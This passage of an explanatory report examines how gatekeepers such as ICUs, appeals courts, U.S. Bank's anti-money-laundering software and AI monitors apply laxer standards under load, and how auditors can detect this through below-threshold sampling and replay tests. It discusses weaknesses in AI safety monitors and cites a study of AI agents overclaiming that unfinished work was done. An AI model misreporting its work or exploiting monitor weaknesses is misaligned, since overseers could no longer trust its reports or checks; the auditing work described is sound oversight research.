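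If an auditor compared only patients whose records still listed intensive care as an option, the comparison would leave out everyone whose goals of care had changed because no bed was free. The unit would then look more consistent than it was. Auditors should therefore adjust only for facts recorded before load could affect them. A fraud analyst who marks accounts "low risk" to clear a queue creates the same problem for anyone who later adjusts for the risk label.

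In Stelfox and colleagues' study, deaths in hospital did not vary with the number of free beds. Some of the changed goals may therefore have spared patients treatment that would not have helped them. If so, similar patients should have had that choice when beds were free.

### Intensive care when the unit is full

Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) had unusually good records for this kind of comparison in *ICU Admission Control*. They used more than 190,000 stays at 15 hospitals to work out how full each unit was at any time, then analysed decisions about 70,133 patients who came through emergency departments and needed medical rather than surgical care. Their measures of severity included a score based on 14 laboratory tests, which are less likely than a nurse's rating to change because staff are rushed, and an estimated risk of death that also took account of long-term illnesses.

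The researchers called an intensive-care unit busy if its occupancy was above the 95th percentile for that unit an hour before the patient left the emergency department. Their published averages imply that about 4% of patients entered intensive care when the unit was busy and about 10% when it was not. After adjustment, admission was 53% less likely when the unit was busy. The admission rate fell at every level of severity, and patients' laboratory scores did not differ between busy and other times. This is strong evidence that the units applied a stricter standard when they were nearly full.

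The size of the effect depends heavily on how "busy" is defined. When Kim and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th, 85th or 75th percentile, the effect was much smaller and disappeared for some groups of patients. In a later analysis of the same 70,133 cases, they counted a unit as congested when more than 90% of its beds were full, which was true for a third of patients. Under that definition, congestion made admission only 9% less likely among patients they classed as eligible for intensive care. An auditor who reports one figure should also report how often the gatekeeper is that busy.

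Besides occupancy, admission depended on how many patients had recently left the unit, how many had recently entered it from the emergency department, and how ill the most recent of these was. Kim and colleagues included these factors after talking to hospital staff, who suggested, for example, that a very sick patient might make the next one seem less ill by comparison. The effect of recent admissions disappeared when the researchers looked back more than three hours. To test for such effects, an auditor needs to know the order in which cases arrived as well as the length of the queue.

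A broader measure of load can also reveal more. In *Association of a novel index of hospital capacity strain*, Anesi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) combined 22 hourly measures from emergency departments, wards and intensive-care units at 27 hospitals. They studied seriously ill patients who did not need a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure. For patients with sepsis, the adjusted chance of admission to intensive care fell from 29.0% during the least strained tenth of the time to 9.3% during the most strained tenth. For those with acute respiratory failure, it fell from 47.2% to 12.1%. The index was not meaningfully linked to patients' characteristics, so a change in case mix is unlikely to explain the drop.

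### Finding out whether the change did harm

A stricter standard isn't necessarily worse. To judge it, an auditor needs to know what happened to the patients the unit turned away but would have admitted on a quieter day. Comparing everyone in intensive care with everyone outside it is misleading, because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, which can make it look harmful even if it helps.

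Load offers a way round this problem because it changes some decisions for reasons unrelated to the patient. Researchers call such a factor an *instrumental variable*. Suppose a unit admits 30% of patients at quiet times and 20% of equally ill patients at busy times. Among all patients, admitted or not, 12.0% have a bad outcome at quiet times and 12.5% at busy times. If the missing admissions caused the extra half a point, it must have come from the 10% of patients whose treatment changed. For those patients, admission lowered the risk by

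(12.5 − 12.0) / (30 − 20) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points.

This method works only if patients are equally ill in busy and quiet periods, and load affects their outcomes only through the admission decision. Suppose crowded wards also give slightly worse care, adding 0.3 points to everyone's risk. Then the lost admissions account for only 0.2 of the 0.5 points, and the true benefit of intensive care is 2 points instead of 5. The error is larger when load has less effect on the decision. If admissions had fallen by only 2 points instead of 10, the same 0.3 points would have added 15 points to the estimated benefit.

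Hu, Chan and colleagues explain in *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU* that a larger sample doesn't fix this *weak instrument* problem. In their study of 21 hospitals, they used only night-time decisions, when occupancy had a stronger effect on transfers to intensive care. They also matched patients who were similar in other respects but faced very different occupancy. Auditors can likewise concentrate on the hours or types of case in which load changes decisions most.

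To isolate the effect of admission, Kim and colleagues adjusted for how crowded each patient's later wards were and checked whether long waits in the emergency department could explain their results. They also looked for signs that busy units were shortening intensive care stays to free beds, and found them among patients having planned surgery but not among the emergency patients they were studying.

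In a simple comparison, intensive-care patients stayed in hospital longer and were readmitted more often. But with load as the instrument, intensive care shortened the average stay by about 1.2 days, or 33%, and made a later move from a ward into intensive care 77% less likely. Readmission within two weeks also appeared 32% less likely, but the margin of error includes zero effect. Intensive care had no measurable effect on deaths.

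Intensive care may still save lives. Using load as an instrument measures the effect of admission only for patients whose admission depends on load. Doctors told Kim and colleagues that patients who were likely to die and could benefit from intensive care would seldom be refused because the unit was full. Because load rarely affects whether these patients are admitted, it can't be used to measure how much they benefit.

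*Association of ICU admission and outcomes in sepsis and acute respiratory failure* (2022) used hospital strain as an instrument for ICU admission in the two patient groups that Anesi and colleagues had studied. Intensive care cut the odds of dying in hospital by 25% for patients with respiratory failure, but raised them by 48% for patients with sepsis and lengthened their stay by 1.32 days. If these estimates are right, the stricter standard at busy times harmed some patients with respiratory failure and protected some with sepsis.

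Worse care for everyone at strained hospitals would not explain the surprising sepsis result. Patients would then do worse at the times when fewer of them entered intensive care, which would make intensive care look better than it is. That could exaggerate the benefit for respiratory failure, but it could not make intensive care look harmful in sepsis. Anesi and colleagues had also checked for this problem by looking at patients who almost always or almost never went to intensive care. Strain could hardly change where these patients went, and it had no detectable link with their deaths or length of stay.

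The earlier Pennsylvania study seemed to show the reverse. Among sepsis patients sent to a ward, the odds of death were 61% higher for each step up in its measure of intensive-care occupancy. But a full unit sends more of the sicker patients to the ward, so the death rate there can rise even if the ward treats patients as well as before. The researchers acknowledged that unrecorded severity might explain the result. An auditor who compares only refused cases at high and low load will have the same problem, and should compare the outcomes of all cases, admitted and refused.

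### A surge of unrelated appeals

Huang studied an event that avoids many of these problems, because the extra load came from one type of case and he measured decisions in another. Each American federal appeals court covers a region, called a circuit, and must act on every appeal filed there. In February 2002 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The board that decided these cases began letting a single member uphold a deportation order without giving reasons, and its output doubled.

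People who lost could appeal directly to a federal appeals court. About three-quarters of those in the surge had first gone before an immigration judge in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which includes California. The caseloads of these two courts jumped by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits rose much less.

Huang left out the immigration cases and looked only at civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright. The extra immigration cases never passed through the trial courts, so they could not have affected the civil rulings by crowding those courts. He also excluded criminal appeals and prisoners' claims, because recent changes in the law could have altered their success rates.

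He then compared the change in the two flooded courts with the change in nine others over the same period, a method called *difference in differences*. Anything that affected all the courts equally, such as a new national law, drops out of the comparison. He counted a ruling as reversed if the appeal court overturned any part of it or sent it back. Between 1999 and 2001, about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth ended this way. The table gives his estimates of how far the surge lowered these rates after three years.

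| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 points | −3.9 points |
| Only those in which every party had a lawyer | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| As above, without the federal government as a party | −6.0 points | −3.6 points |

The first row implies that the Second Circuit reversed more than a third fewer rulings than it otherwise would have, and the Ninth about 30% fewer. The other rows test two alternative explanations for the fall in reversals. Court staff handle appeals by people without lawyers differently, so a change in those cases might have caused it. Government lawyers might also have been too busy with immigration cases to do their usual work. The fall remained when Huang excluded both groups of cases.

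Judicial vacancies provided a second test. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen judgeships fell vacant, and the Senate left them unfilled. Each remaining judge had a heavier load, even though the number of cases did not surge. Reversals dropped, then recovered sharply after four new judges arrived in the second half of 1998. A formal change in legal doctrine would have had to appear and then vanish within about two years to produce this pattern.

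The vacancies also make a political explanation unlikely. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and President Clinton, a Democrat, nominated all the replacements. The departures and the arrivals both increased the Democratic share of the court, yet reversals fell when the judges left and rose when their replacements arrived. During the later surge, the neighbouring Third Circuit gained judges appointed by President Bush at about the same rate as the Second Circuit, but its reversals stayed steady.

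Huang considered whether weaker civil appeals could explain the fall in reversals. The number of civil appeals declined gradually in the flooded courts, as it did elsewhere, with no sudden shift when the surge began. He also considered whether the September 11 attacks had disrupted work in New York. That effect should have appeared at once and faded, but the fall in reversals grew as immigration cases accumulated, and it also occurred in the Ninth Circuit, on the other side of the country. Two controversial changes in court procedure came too late to have caused the fall.

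The steady number of appeals suggests that few litigants noticed the change. Even the vacancy crisis, which the chief judge publicly declared an emergency, did not visibly affect how many people appealed. Huang points out that someone deciding whether to appeal in 2005 would have found few recent decisions on the same issue and would probably have relied on cases from before the surge.

This is some of the best evidence that load can change a standard, because it combines an outside cause, unrelated cases and a second episode in which the load rose and fell. However, only two courts were flooded, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported margins. The records also don't identify judges or show how the change happened. The courts may have relied more on staff, heard less oral argument or postponed difficult appeals. Huang also found a fall when he grouped appeals by filing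 date, so postponement is less likely to explain the whole change, but his data end while the surge was still under way.

The results also don't show that the courts made more mistakes. An appeal judge is useful partly because she has more time to think than the trial judge did. If she loses that time, deferring to the trial judge may be sensible, and forcing her to reverse as often as before could introduce new errors. Huang also warns against applying his figures to other courts, because cases differ in difficulty and courts may handle extra work in different ways.

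### What an AI monitor must record

An operator can use Huang's design if the same reviewers handle more than one kind of case. Suppose a team checks alerts from two monitors, one on an AI coding assistant and one on a customer-service chatbot, and a product launch doubles the chatbot alerts. The auditor should look at the coding alerts, because the launch increased the reviewers' load without changing the coding assistant or its users.

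| Share of coding alerts that reviewers confirm | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that also handles chatbot alerts | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Team that handles no chatbot alerts | 21% | 20% | −1 point |

The extra load caused an estimated fall of 4 points. Calculating this requires the operator's records of which product each alert came from, which team handled it, and when it arrived and was decided. Arrival times matter because a busy team may decide the easy alerts first.

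The operator also needs a measure of severity that doesn't change with load. The monitor's live score may not be suitable, since a busy system might have produced it with a smaller model or after reading only part of a conversation. The operator can keep the original inputs and later rescore every case with one fixed version of the model. If privacy rules forbid keeping the inputs, the operator can run a small fixed model on each case when it arrives and store only that score.

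Each record should include the load just before the decision, with separate figures for computing power, the queue and the number of reviewers on duty. It should also identify the threshold and written rule in force, so that the auditor can distinguish announced changes from unannounced drift. The operator should keep these details for cases that passed, expired or disappeared from the queue, as well as those the monitor flagged. If there are too many passed cases to store, a random sample is enough, provided the operator records what fraction it kept.

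When a program makes the decision from a score alone, the auditor may not need a regression, because sorting each hour's cases by score will show where flagging begins. The sorted records would clearly show the imaginary bank's threshold rising from 0.80 to 0.87 on a busy day. Regression becomes useful when people make the decision or when several scores and rules combine.

To find out whether the busy-day standard did harm, the operator also needs to know how cases turned out, including those the monitor passed. For a fraud monitor, the outcome might be a confirmed loss within 90 days. Load is a doubtful instrument if overload also delays the freezing of stolen accounts, because losses would then rise even if the monitor flagged the same payments. Recording when the bank froze each account would let the auditor check for this.

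## Testing the cases a gatekeeper did not flag

Decision records cannot show how many bad cases a monitor missed, because nobody investigates the cases it passes. In *below-threshold testing*, reviewers examine a sample of those cases and count how many the monitor should have flagged.

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for about five years. The tests showed that the bank was missing a great deal of suspicious activity, and it stopped running them in 2012. The public record is unusually detailed because the bank's parent company signed an agreement with prosecutors accepting their account of the facts.

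### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In 2004 U.S. Bank began using a program called SearchSpace to find them. According to the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, one of its tools, Security Blanket, scored every transaction each month by how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. As with any relative criterion, an account with a high score could escape review because others scored higher, as the same office noted in its *Complaint* (2018).

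The other tool was a set of 22 rules, called Queries, that looked for signs of suspicious activity. The bank capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. It also chose which alerts to investigate from several rules on wire transfers. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts (perhaps with some duplicates), and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Under a separate "90-day rule", an account that had produced an alert in the past 90 days could not trigger a new one from the Queries, even if the first had led to a report.

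The bank capped both Security Blanket and its busiest Queries, and its own documents from as early as 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". When it lowered the Security Blanket cap, its memos usually argued that investigators should spend their time on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That can be a good reason to move staff between tools, but it doesn't explain the caps on Queries.

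For much of this period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". He projected that the bank would file 47% more reports that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer. He wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. In 2012 it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

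### What the tests found

The December 2009 memo also described tests in which investigators examined 47 items that fell just outside the alert threshold, and 17 of them led to reports to the authorities. The memo gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Two years later, the employee who ran the tests said the rate had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year on the four Queries he tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an overall average of 50%.

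Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and get a review anyway. This claim came from a small sample in which fewer than half had done so, and it ignored the delay. The bank's parent later accepted that the main reason was that the tests kept revealing a problem the bank was not fixing. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them.

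An examiner at the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents showing monthly alert targets and some test results. But it did not disclose that resources determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. An auditor who receives a list of thresholds should therefore also ask how the operator chose them.

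In 2014 a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits. A consultant then sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the Query limits in 2013 and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. For Security Blanket the figure was 21 of 97, or 22%. These samples were small, but large enough to expose such a common problem. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 27% to 50%.

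The bank later re-examined old transactions, mostly from six-month periods. This review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on about $719 million of transactions. FinCEN's figures show that the caps were not the only cause.

| Reason the bank had missed the activity | Late reports | Value of transactions | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts | 1,528 | over $318 million | about $210,000 |
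| Poor checks on high-risk customers and users of its cash vaults | 162 | over $380 million | about $2.3 million |
| No proper monitoring of Western Union transfers | 431 | over $12 million | about $28,000 |

The caps lasted at least five years, so a full re-examination would have found more.

In February 2018 the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to a $528 million penalty to settle criminal charges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but counted the company's payment to prosecutors towards it, so the bank owed only $70 million more. U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total across all agencies at $613 million, which covered other failures as well as the caps, including the Western Union transfers.

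In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate. By the time of the 2018 settlement, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

### Deciding which cases to sample

Below-threshold testing starts with a list of every way a case can escape review. U.S. Bank sampled alerts just below its limits, but this could not reveal the effect of the 90-day rule, which blocked alerts regardless of score. The consultant looked at three Queries and estimated that the rule had suppressed as many as 6,000 useful alerts in 2013. Western Union transfers by people without an account never entered the software, so they had no score and could not appear in such a sample.

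For an AI monitor, the list would include requests whose check timed out, requests that a low-compute first classifier never passed on, traffic outside the monitored sample, and cases that closed without review after waiting too long. The auditor should count the cases in each group before drawing a sample, because they will need the counts to turn the results into an estimate.

### Estimating the number of misses

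Suppose a monitor passed 100,000 cases last month. An auditor draws 1,000 of them at random, and reviewers conclude that the monitor should have flagged 12. That is 1.2% of the sample, which suggests about 1,200 misses in all.

The sample's miss rate may be too high or too low by chance, so the auditor should also report a range for the total number of misses. The 95% range is roughly 620 to 2,090. If there were only 620 misses in total, a sample of this size would contain 12 or more of them only one time in forty, and if there were 2,090, it would contain 12 or fewer just as rarely. Reviewing four times as many cases would roughly halve the width of the range. With 48 misses in a sample of 4,000, it would run from about 890 to 1,590.

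Finding no misses in 1,000 cases would not prove there were none. If 300 of the 100,000 were misses, each sampled case would have a 99.7% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 1,000 were harmless would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out many more than 300 misses, but not 200 or 100. To estimate this limit quickly, the auditor can divide three by the sample size, which gives 0.3%.

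The estimate is more useful when compared with the number of cases the monitor caught. If reviewers confirmed 800 of the cases it flagged that month, it caught 800 out of about 2,000, or 40%. Given the range for the misses, the share caught could be from 28% to 56%.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

In a simple random sample, most of the reviewed cases are obviously harmless. The auditor can learn more about the effect of load by dividing the cases into groups and sampling more heavily just below the threshold and at busy times. The same 1,000 reviews might then give these results.

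| Group of suppressed cases | Cases | Sampled | Should have been flagged | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, busy times | 5,000 | 250 | 30 (12%) | 600 |
| Just below the threshold, quiet times | 5,000 | 150 | 9 (6%) | 300 |
| All others | 90,000 | 600 | 2 (0.33%) | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 41 | 1,200 |

The auditor has to multiply each group's rate by the size of that group before adding the results. An auditor who skipped this step would see 41 misses in 1,000 cases and report 4,100 misses instead of 1,200. Rates can differ widely between groups. At U.S. Bank, about half of the alerts just below its Query limits led to reports, but the later re-examination, which covered a much wider set of transactions, produced one report for every 11 alerts.

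In this example, cases just below the threshold were twice as likely to be misses at busy times as at quiet times. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone. A difference like this is expected if the threshold rises with load, because the cases just below it are then more suspicious. Cases that the monitor would have flagged on a quiet day should form a separate group if there are enough of them, since every miss among them results directly from the higher threshold.

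The large group of low-scoring cases still needs a substantial sample. With only two misses found in 600 cases, the whole group could contain anywhere from about 40 to 1,080 misses. If the auditor can review more cases, most of them should come from this group.

### Reviewing without knowing the score

Reviewers may expect a case to be harmless if they know it fell below the threshold, and may look for mistakes if they know it came from a busy day. The auditor should therefore hide the score, the original decision and the load from them, and mix the sampled cases with some that the monitor flagged. The auditor may also need to hide the date, because staff often remember which weeks were busy.

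The reviewers also need enough time. If an overloaded team judges the sample at its usual hurried pace, it will repeat the mistakes that the test is meant to find. The auditor can draw cases during the busy period and have people review them later. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take one person about eight weeks.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and these matter a great deal when misses are rare. Reviewers who wrongly mark 1% of harmless cases as harmful would mark about 10 in a sample of 1,000, even if the monitor had missed nothing. If they marked 12, almost all of those could be errors. A second person should check every case the first one marks, which adds little work, and some of the cases the first one cleared.

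Whoever runs the test should not report to the person who would have to pay for more reviewers. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed SearchSpace also ran the below-threshold tests and wrote the minutes that misstated why they ended. He also prepared the bank's "validation" of the software and asked a colleague to sign it, although the OCC had recommended independent validation.

### Finding rare and severe cases

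Random sampling works badly for very rare events. If five of the 100,000 suppressed cases involve a planned attack or a major laundering scheme, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to review about 45,000. A count of misses also gives a small suspicious transfer the same weight as a huge one. In U.S. Bank's re-examination, the 162 reports on high-risk customers and cash vaults covered more money than the 1,528 reports from suppressed alerts.

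An auditor can look for cases that a gatekeeper did not flag by working backwards from a known incident. Police inquiries, customer complaints and court orders point to cases that the gatekeeper should perhaps have caught. In July 2010 U.S. Bank's staff proposed a database to track subpoenas and other legal demands, and expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer in charge replied that this was "not practical" until there were people to handle the alerts, and the bank did not adopt the proposal at the time.

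Subpoenas can point to mistakes that below-threshold testing would miss, as in the case of Scott Tucker, a customer later convicted of running an illegal lending business. His companies took in more than $2 billion, most of it through U.S. Bank. In April 2011, SearchSpace raised an alert on an account linked to his brother. An analyst asked the bank's staff to explain the transactions, then closed the alert before getting an answer because the deadline was near. Below-threshold testing would not have caught this mistake because the alert was above the threshold. But the bank had also received subpoenas about Tucker's businesses from 2009 onwards, and these could have led investigators to him.

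Another method is to run a slower and better detector over all the suppressed cases and review those it scores highest. An AI company could do this overnight with a model too expensive to use on live traffic. This can find severe cases that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but it doesn't estimate how many cases were missed in total, because the second detector may overlook the same things as the first. Planting known cases can also test whether the monitor recognises a particular danger.

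### Why finding misses does not mean flagging everything

Someone running a monitor could fairly object that a test which finds misses proves very little, because every monitor needs a threshold and the cases just below it will always include a few that matter. Lowering the threshold brings in more false alarms, which take up time reviewers could spend on better leads.

Some of the evidence from U.S. Bank supports this objection. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if the Security Blanket limit had been 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500. The higher limit would have allowed 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months. If the bank had opened them all, it would have filed one report for every 29. An operator that, like the imaginary bank, was willing to accept nine false alarms for each real case would not have opened them.

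With the capped Queries, by contrast, 30% to 80% of the extra alerts led to reports. When half of them do, there is only one false alarm per report, and few operators would call that a waste. The bank might reasonably have demanded a higher yield than it would for confirmed fraud, since a report records only a suspicion, but these rates were still strong evidence that it had set the limits far too low.

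As with the imaginary bank's unopened files, a threshold is too high only if the share of real cases just below it exceeds the share at which the operator has said it would act. Finding some misses is therefore not enough to show that a threshold is too high. The test may also show that some thresholds are too low, and raising those would free reviewers for more productive alerts.

### Thresholds set by risk or by staffing

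The *Complaint* describes a risk-based threshold as one that produces every alert at or above the score for "a certain level of risk". The operator chooses that level by weighing the harm of a miss against the burden of a false alarm, then works out how many reviewers it needs. An operator that sets the threshold by staffing starts from the number of alerts its reviewers can handle.

| Question for the operator | Threshold set by risk | Threshold set by staffing |
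|---|---|---|
| How did you choose the number? | From the harm of misses and the cost of false alarms | From the number of alerts the team can review |
| What would make you change it? | New evidence about risk | Hiring, departures or a new budget |
| What did you do when tests found many misses? | Lowered it, or recorded why not | Left it alone, or stopped testing |

The settings alone may not show that staffing determined a threshold. A new anti-money-laundering officer, who joined U.S. Bank in July 2012, ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the staff replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, but chose them to reproduce the old limit of about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610. Anyone who checked the software would have found a score threshold with no cap, and could have learned that it was based on staffing only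 from the history of how it was chosen.

Operators sometimes have to raise a threshold during a surge. The standard is still based on risk rather than staffing if the original threshold stays on record and returns when the surge ends. U.S. Bank's caps lasted for years, and growth in its business made them stricter. Being open about the caps might not have made them acceptable, since FinCEN said in 2018 that it had already told the industry it considered alert caps based on staff numbers reckless.

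### What US regulators said in 2025 and 2026

US policy has since moved towards giving banks more freedom over where they focus their effort. In April 2025 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department would push to let banks "de-prioritize lower risks". A year later FinCEN (2026) proposed rules under which banks would direct more resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. The agency acknowledged that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Under the proposal, a bank that had properly set up its programme could face enforcement action only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out.

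Under the proposal, a lack of staff would not be an excuse. Examiners would check whether a bank's spending follows from its risk assessment, and whether it knows, or should know, of resource problems that could stop the programme from working. In one of FinCEN's examples, a bank's testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk. Its programme would not count as reasonably designed. Under these rules, a bank could probably defend reviewing fewer low-risk alerts, but it would have much more trouble defending caps that its own tests had shown for years to be harmful.

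These rules are not yet in force. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October.

Guidance on testing the software has also changed. In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the main guidance on bank models, issued in 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring but excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so it may not apply to tools like U.S. Bank's Queries. The OCC also says it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. An auditor who wants a bank to test below its thresholds should therefore rely on the legal duty to report suspicious activity, which the new guidance does not change.

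## Running the same cases again under different load

Comparisons of past decisions always leave some doubt about whether the busy-day cases were like the quiet-day ones. An operator can remove that doubt with a *replay test*, which sends the same set of cases through the live system when it is quiet and again when it is busy. The case mix then can't explain a difference in the verdicts.

### Building the set and running it

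The set needs many borderline cases, because a small change in the standard affects only those. The imaginary bank could use payments that scored between 0.73 and 0.87. It should also add some clear cases. If a payment scoring 0.99 passes at high load, a slightly higher threshold can't be the reason, and the operator should look for a check that timed out or never ran. Before the first run, someone with plenty of time should decide the correct verdict on each case.

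The test cases must go through the same filters as real traffic, with the same time limits and priority. For each case, the operator keeps the same records as for live requests, along with the load and the verdict. The model version is easy to lose track of. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, used the "latest" version of a model in its main experiments and recorded the exact version only in a separate stability study.

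Some systems store their answers and return them when the same request comes in again. The second run would then repeat the first run's verdicts whatever the load, so the operator has to bypass the store. Test cases should also not take review places from real cases. A bank that can review 200 payments a day can record whether each test payment's score exceeded that day's threshold, without sending the payment to a reviewer.

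If the system is updated between runs, the resulting change could look like an effect of load. To check for this, the operator can run the set four times in the order quiet, busy, busy, quiet. If the system hasn't changed, the two quiet runs should agree except for ordinary randomness, and so should the two busy ones. The operator can also create artificial load on a copy of the system to test it at twice the record traffic. But a copy may lack the software that adjusts thresholds on the live system, so testing it should supplement the live test.

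### Counting the changes in each direction

Suppose a set of 2,000 cases gives these results.

| | Flagged at high load | Passed at high load |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at low load | 370 | 30 |
| Passed at low load | 10 | 1,590 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 1,960 cases that got the same verdict twice. It takes the difference between the two kinds of change, squares it and divides by their total:

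(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

The gatekeeper flagged 400 of 2,000 cases at low load and 380 of the same cases at high load, a net drop of one percentage point with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If load had no effect, a change this large would occur in only about two tests in 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.002). With the same flag rates in two separate samples of 2,000 cases, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points, too wide to distinguish the drop from chance.

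Noise changes verdicts about equally often in both directions, so it tends to cancel out. If the chance of a flag is *p* at low load and *q* at high load, a case changes from flag to pass with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and from pass to flag with probability *q*(1 − *p*). The difference is *p* − *q*, so the surplus of changes in one direction measures how far the standard has moved.

If 21 decisions changed one way and 19 the other, McNemar's statistic would be only 0.1, which is consistent with noise. The standard could still have shifted by up to 0.7 points, given the margin of error.

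A loss of accuracy can also be hidden when equal numbers of decisions change in each direction. Suppose that at high load, 20 bad cases change from flag to pass and 20 harmless ones change from pass to flag, perhaps because the busy system uses a weaker model. McNemar's statistic for the whole set is zero, yet the gatekeeper makes 40 more mistakes. The operator can catch this by testing the bad and harmless cases separately, which gives a statistic of 20 for each group. Yorke found a similar pattern after changing an AI judge's instructions to put accuracy first. The share of outcomes that changed rose by 6.7 percentage points, while the overall score barely moved.

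McNemar's test assumes that cases change independently. If one faulty server caused all 30 changes within ten minutes, they are a single event, and the *p*-value is much too small. The operator should spread the test over several busy periods. If the results shifted the same way in each of six periods, that would be fairly good evidence, since chance alone would produce it only about 3% of the time.

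### How many cases to use

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, an operator needs roughly 8 × *c* / *d*² cases, where *c* is the share of verdicts that change in either direction and *d* is the net shift.

| Verdicts that change | Net shift | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 1,600 |
| 4% | 1 point | 3,100 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 6,300 |
| 4% | 0.5 points | 12,600 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many cases. Adding borderline cases usually requires fewer new cases than enlarging the whole set, because it makes the shift within the set larger.

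The operator must then convert the result back to real traffic. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 test cases were borderline payments and all 40 changes occurred among them, for a net shift of 2% in that group. Only 3% of the bank's real payments are borderline, scoring between 0.73 and 0.87, so the shift affects about 0.06% of all payments, or 12 on a day with 20,000. The bank's increase in its threshold from 0.80 to 0.87 would be far easier to detect, because every test payment scoring between those two thresholds would change from flag to pass and none would change from pass to flag.

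### How consistent AI judges are

Repeated runs at constant load show how much noise to expect. Several studies have measured this for language models that act as judges, with widely varying results. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models repeat the same judgements ten times through Google's cloud service, with the version fixed and sampling randomness switched off. On one widely used set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Where Gemini's verdicts changed at all, they differed about 40% of the time.

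These differences greatly affect how many cases a replay test needs. To detect a one-point shift, an operator would need about 900 cases if the gatekeeper were as steady as Haiku, but about 4,000 if it changed 5% of its verdicts by chance. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes of the changes, so varying load on the cloud service may have caused some of them. An operator that runs its own model can check this with vLLM's batch-invariance setting. Any change that remains with the setting on must come from something other than batch size.

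In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a steadier judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assessed how honestly AI agents had reported 774 unfinished pieces of work. It judged each one eight times and reached the same verdict all eight times on 91.1%. In 43 of the other 69, its verdicts differed on whether the agent had claimed to be finished or had merely failed to mention what was missing. An operator who finds this kind of pattern can make verdicts more consistent by clarifying the rule for that distinction.

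Scores can help find borderline cases in advance. In the stability study from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a specialised model judged the same cases five times, and about 3% of its verdicts on one test set changed at least once. Every change was on a case with an average score within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff.

The instructions must also stay identical between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges and found that rewording a request changed more verdicts than repeating it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random changes of verdict from biases such as preferring whichever answer comes first. Steady biases are less of a problem, because a bias that is equally strong in both runs cancels out when the operator compares them.

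### Planting cases among a person's work

Replay tests work less well for human reviewers, who may remember a case they have seen before. Airports instead use *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to respond as if the threat were real. The screener then learns that it was artificial, and the airport records whether they spotted it.

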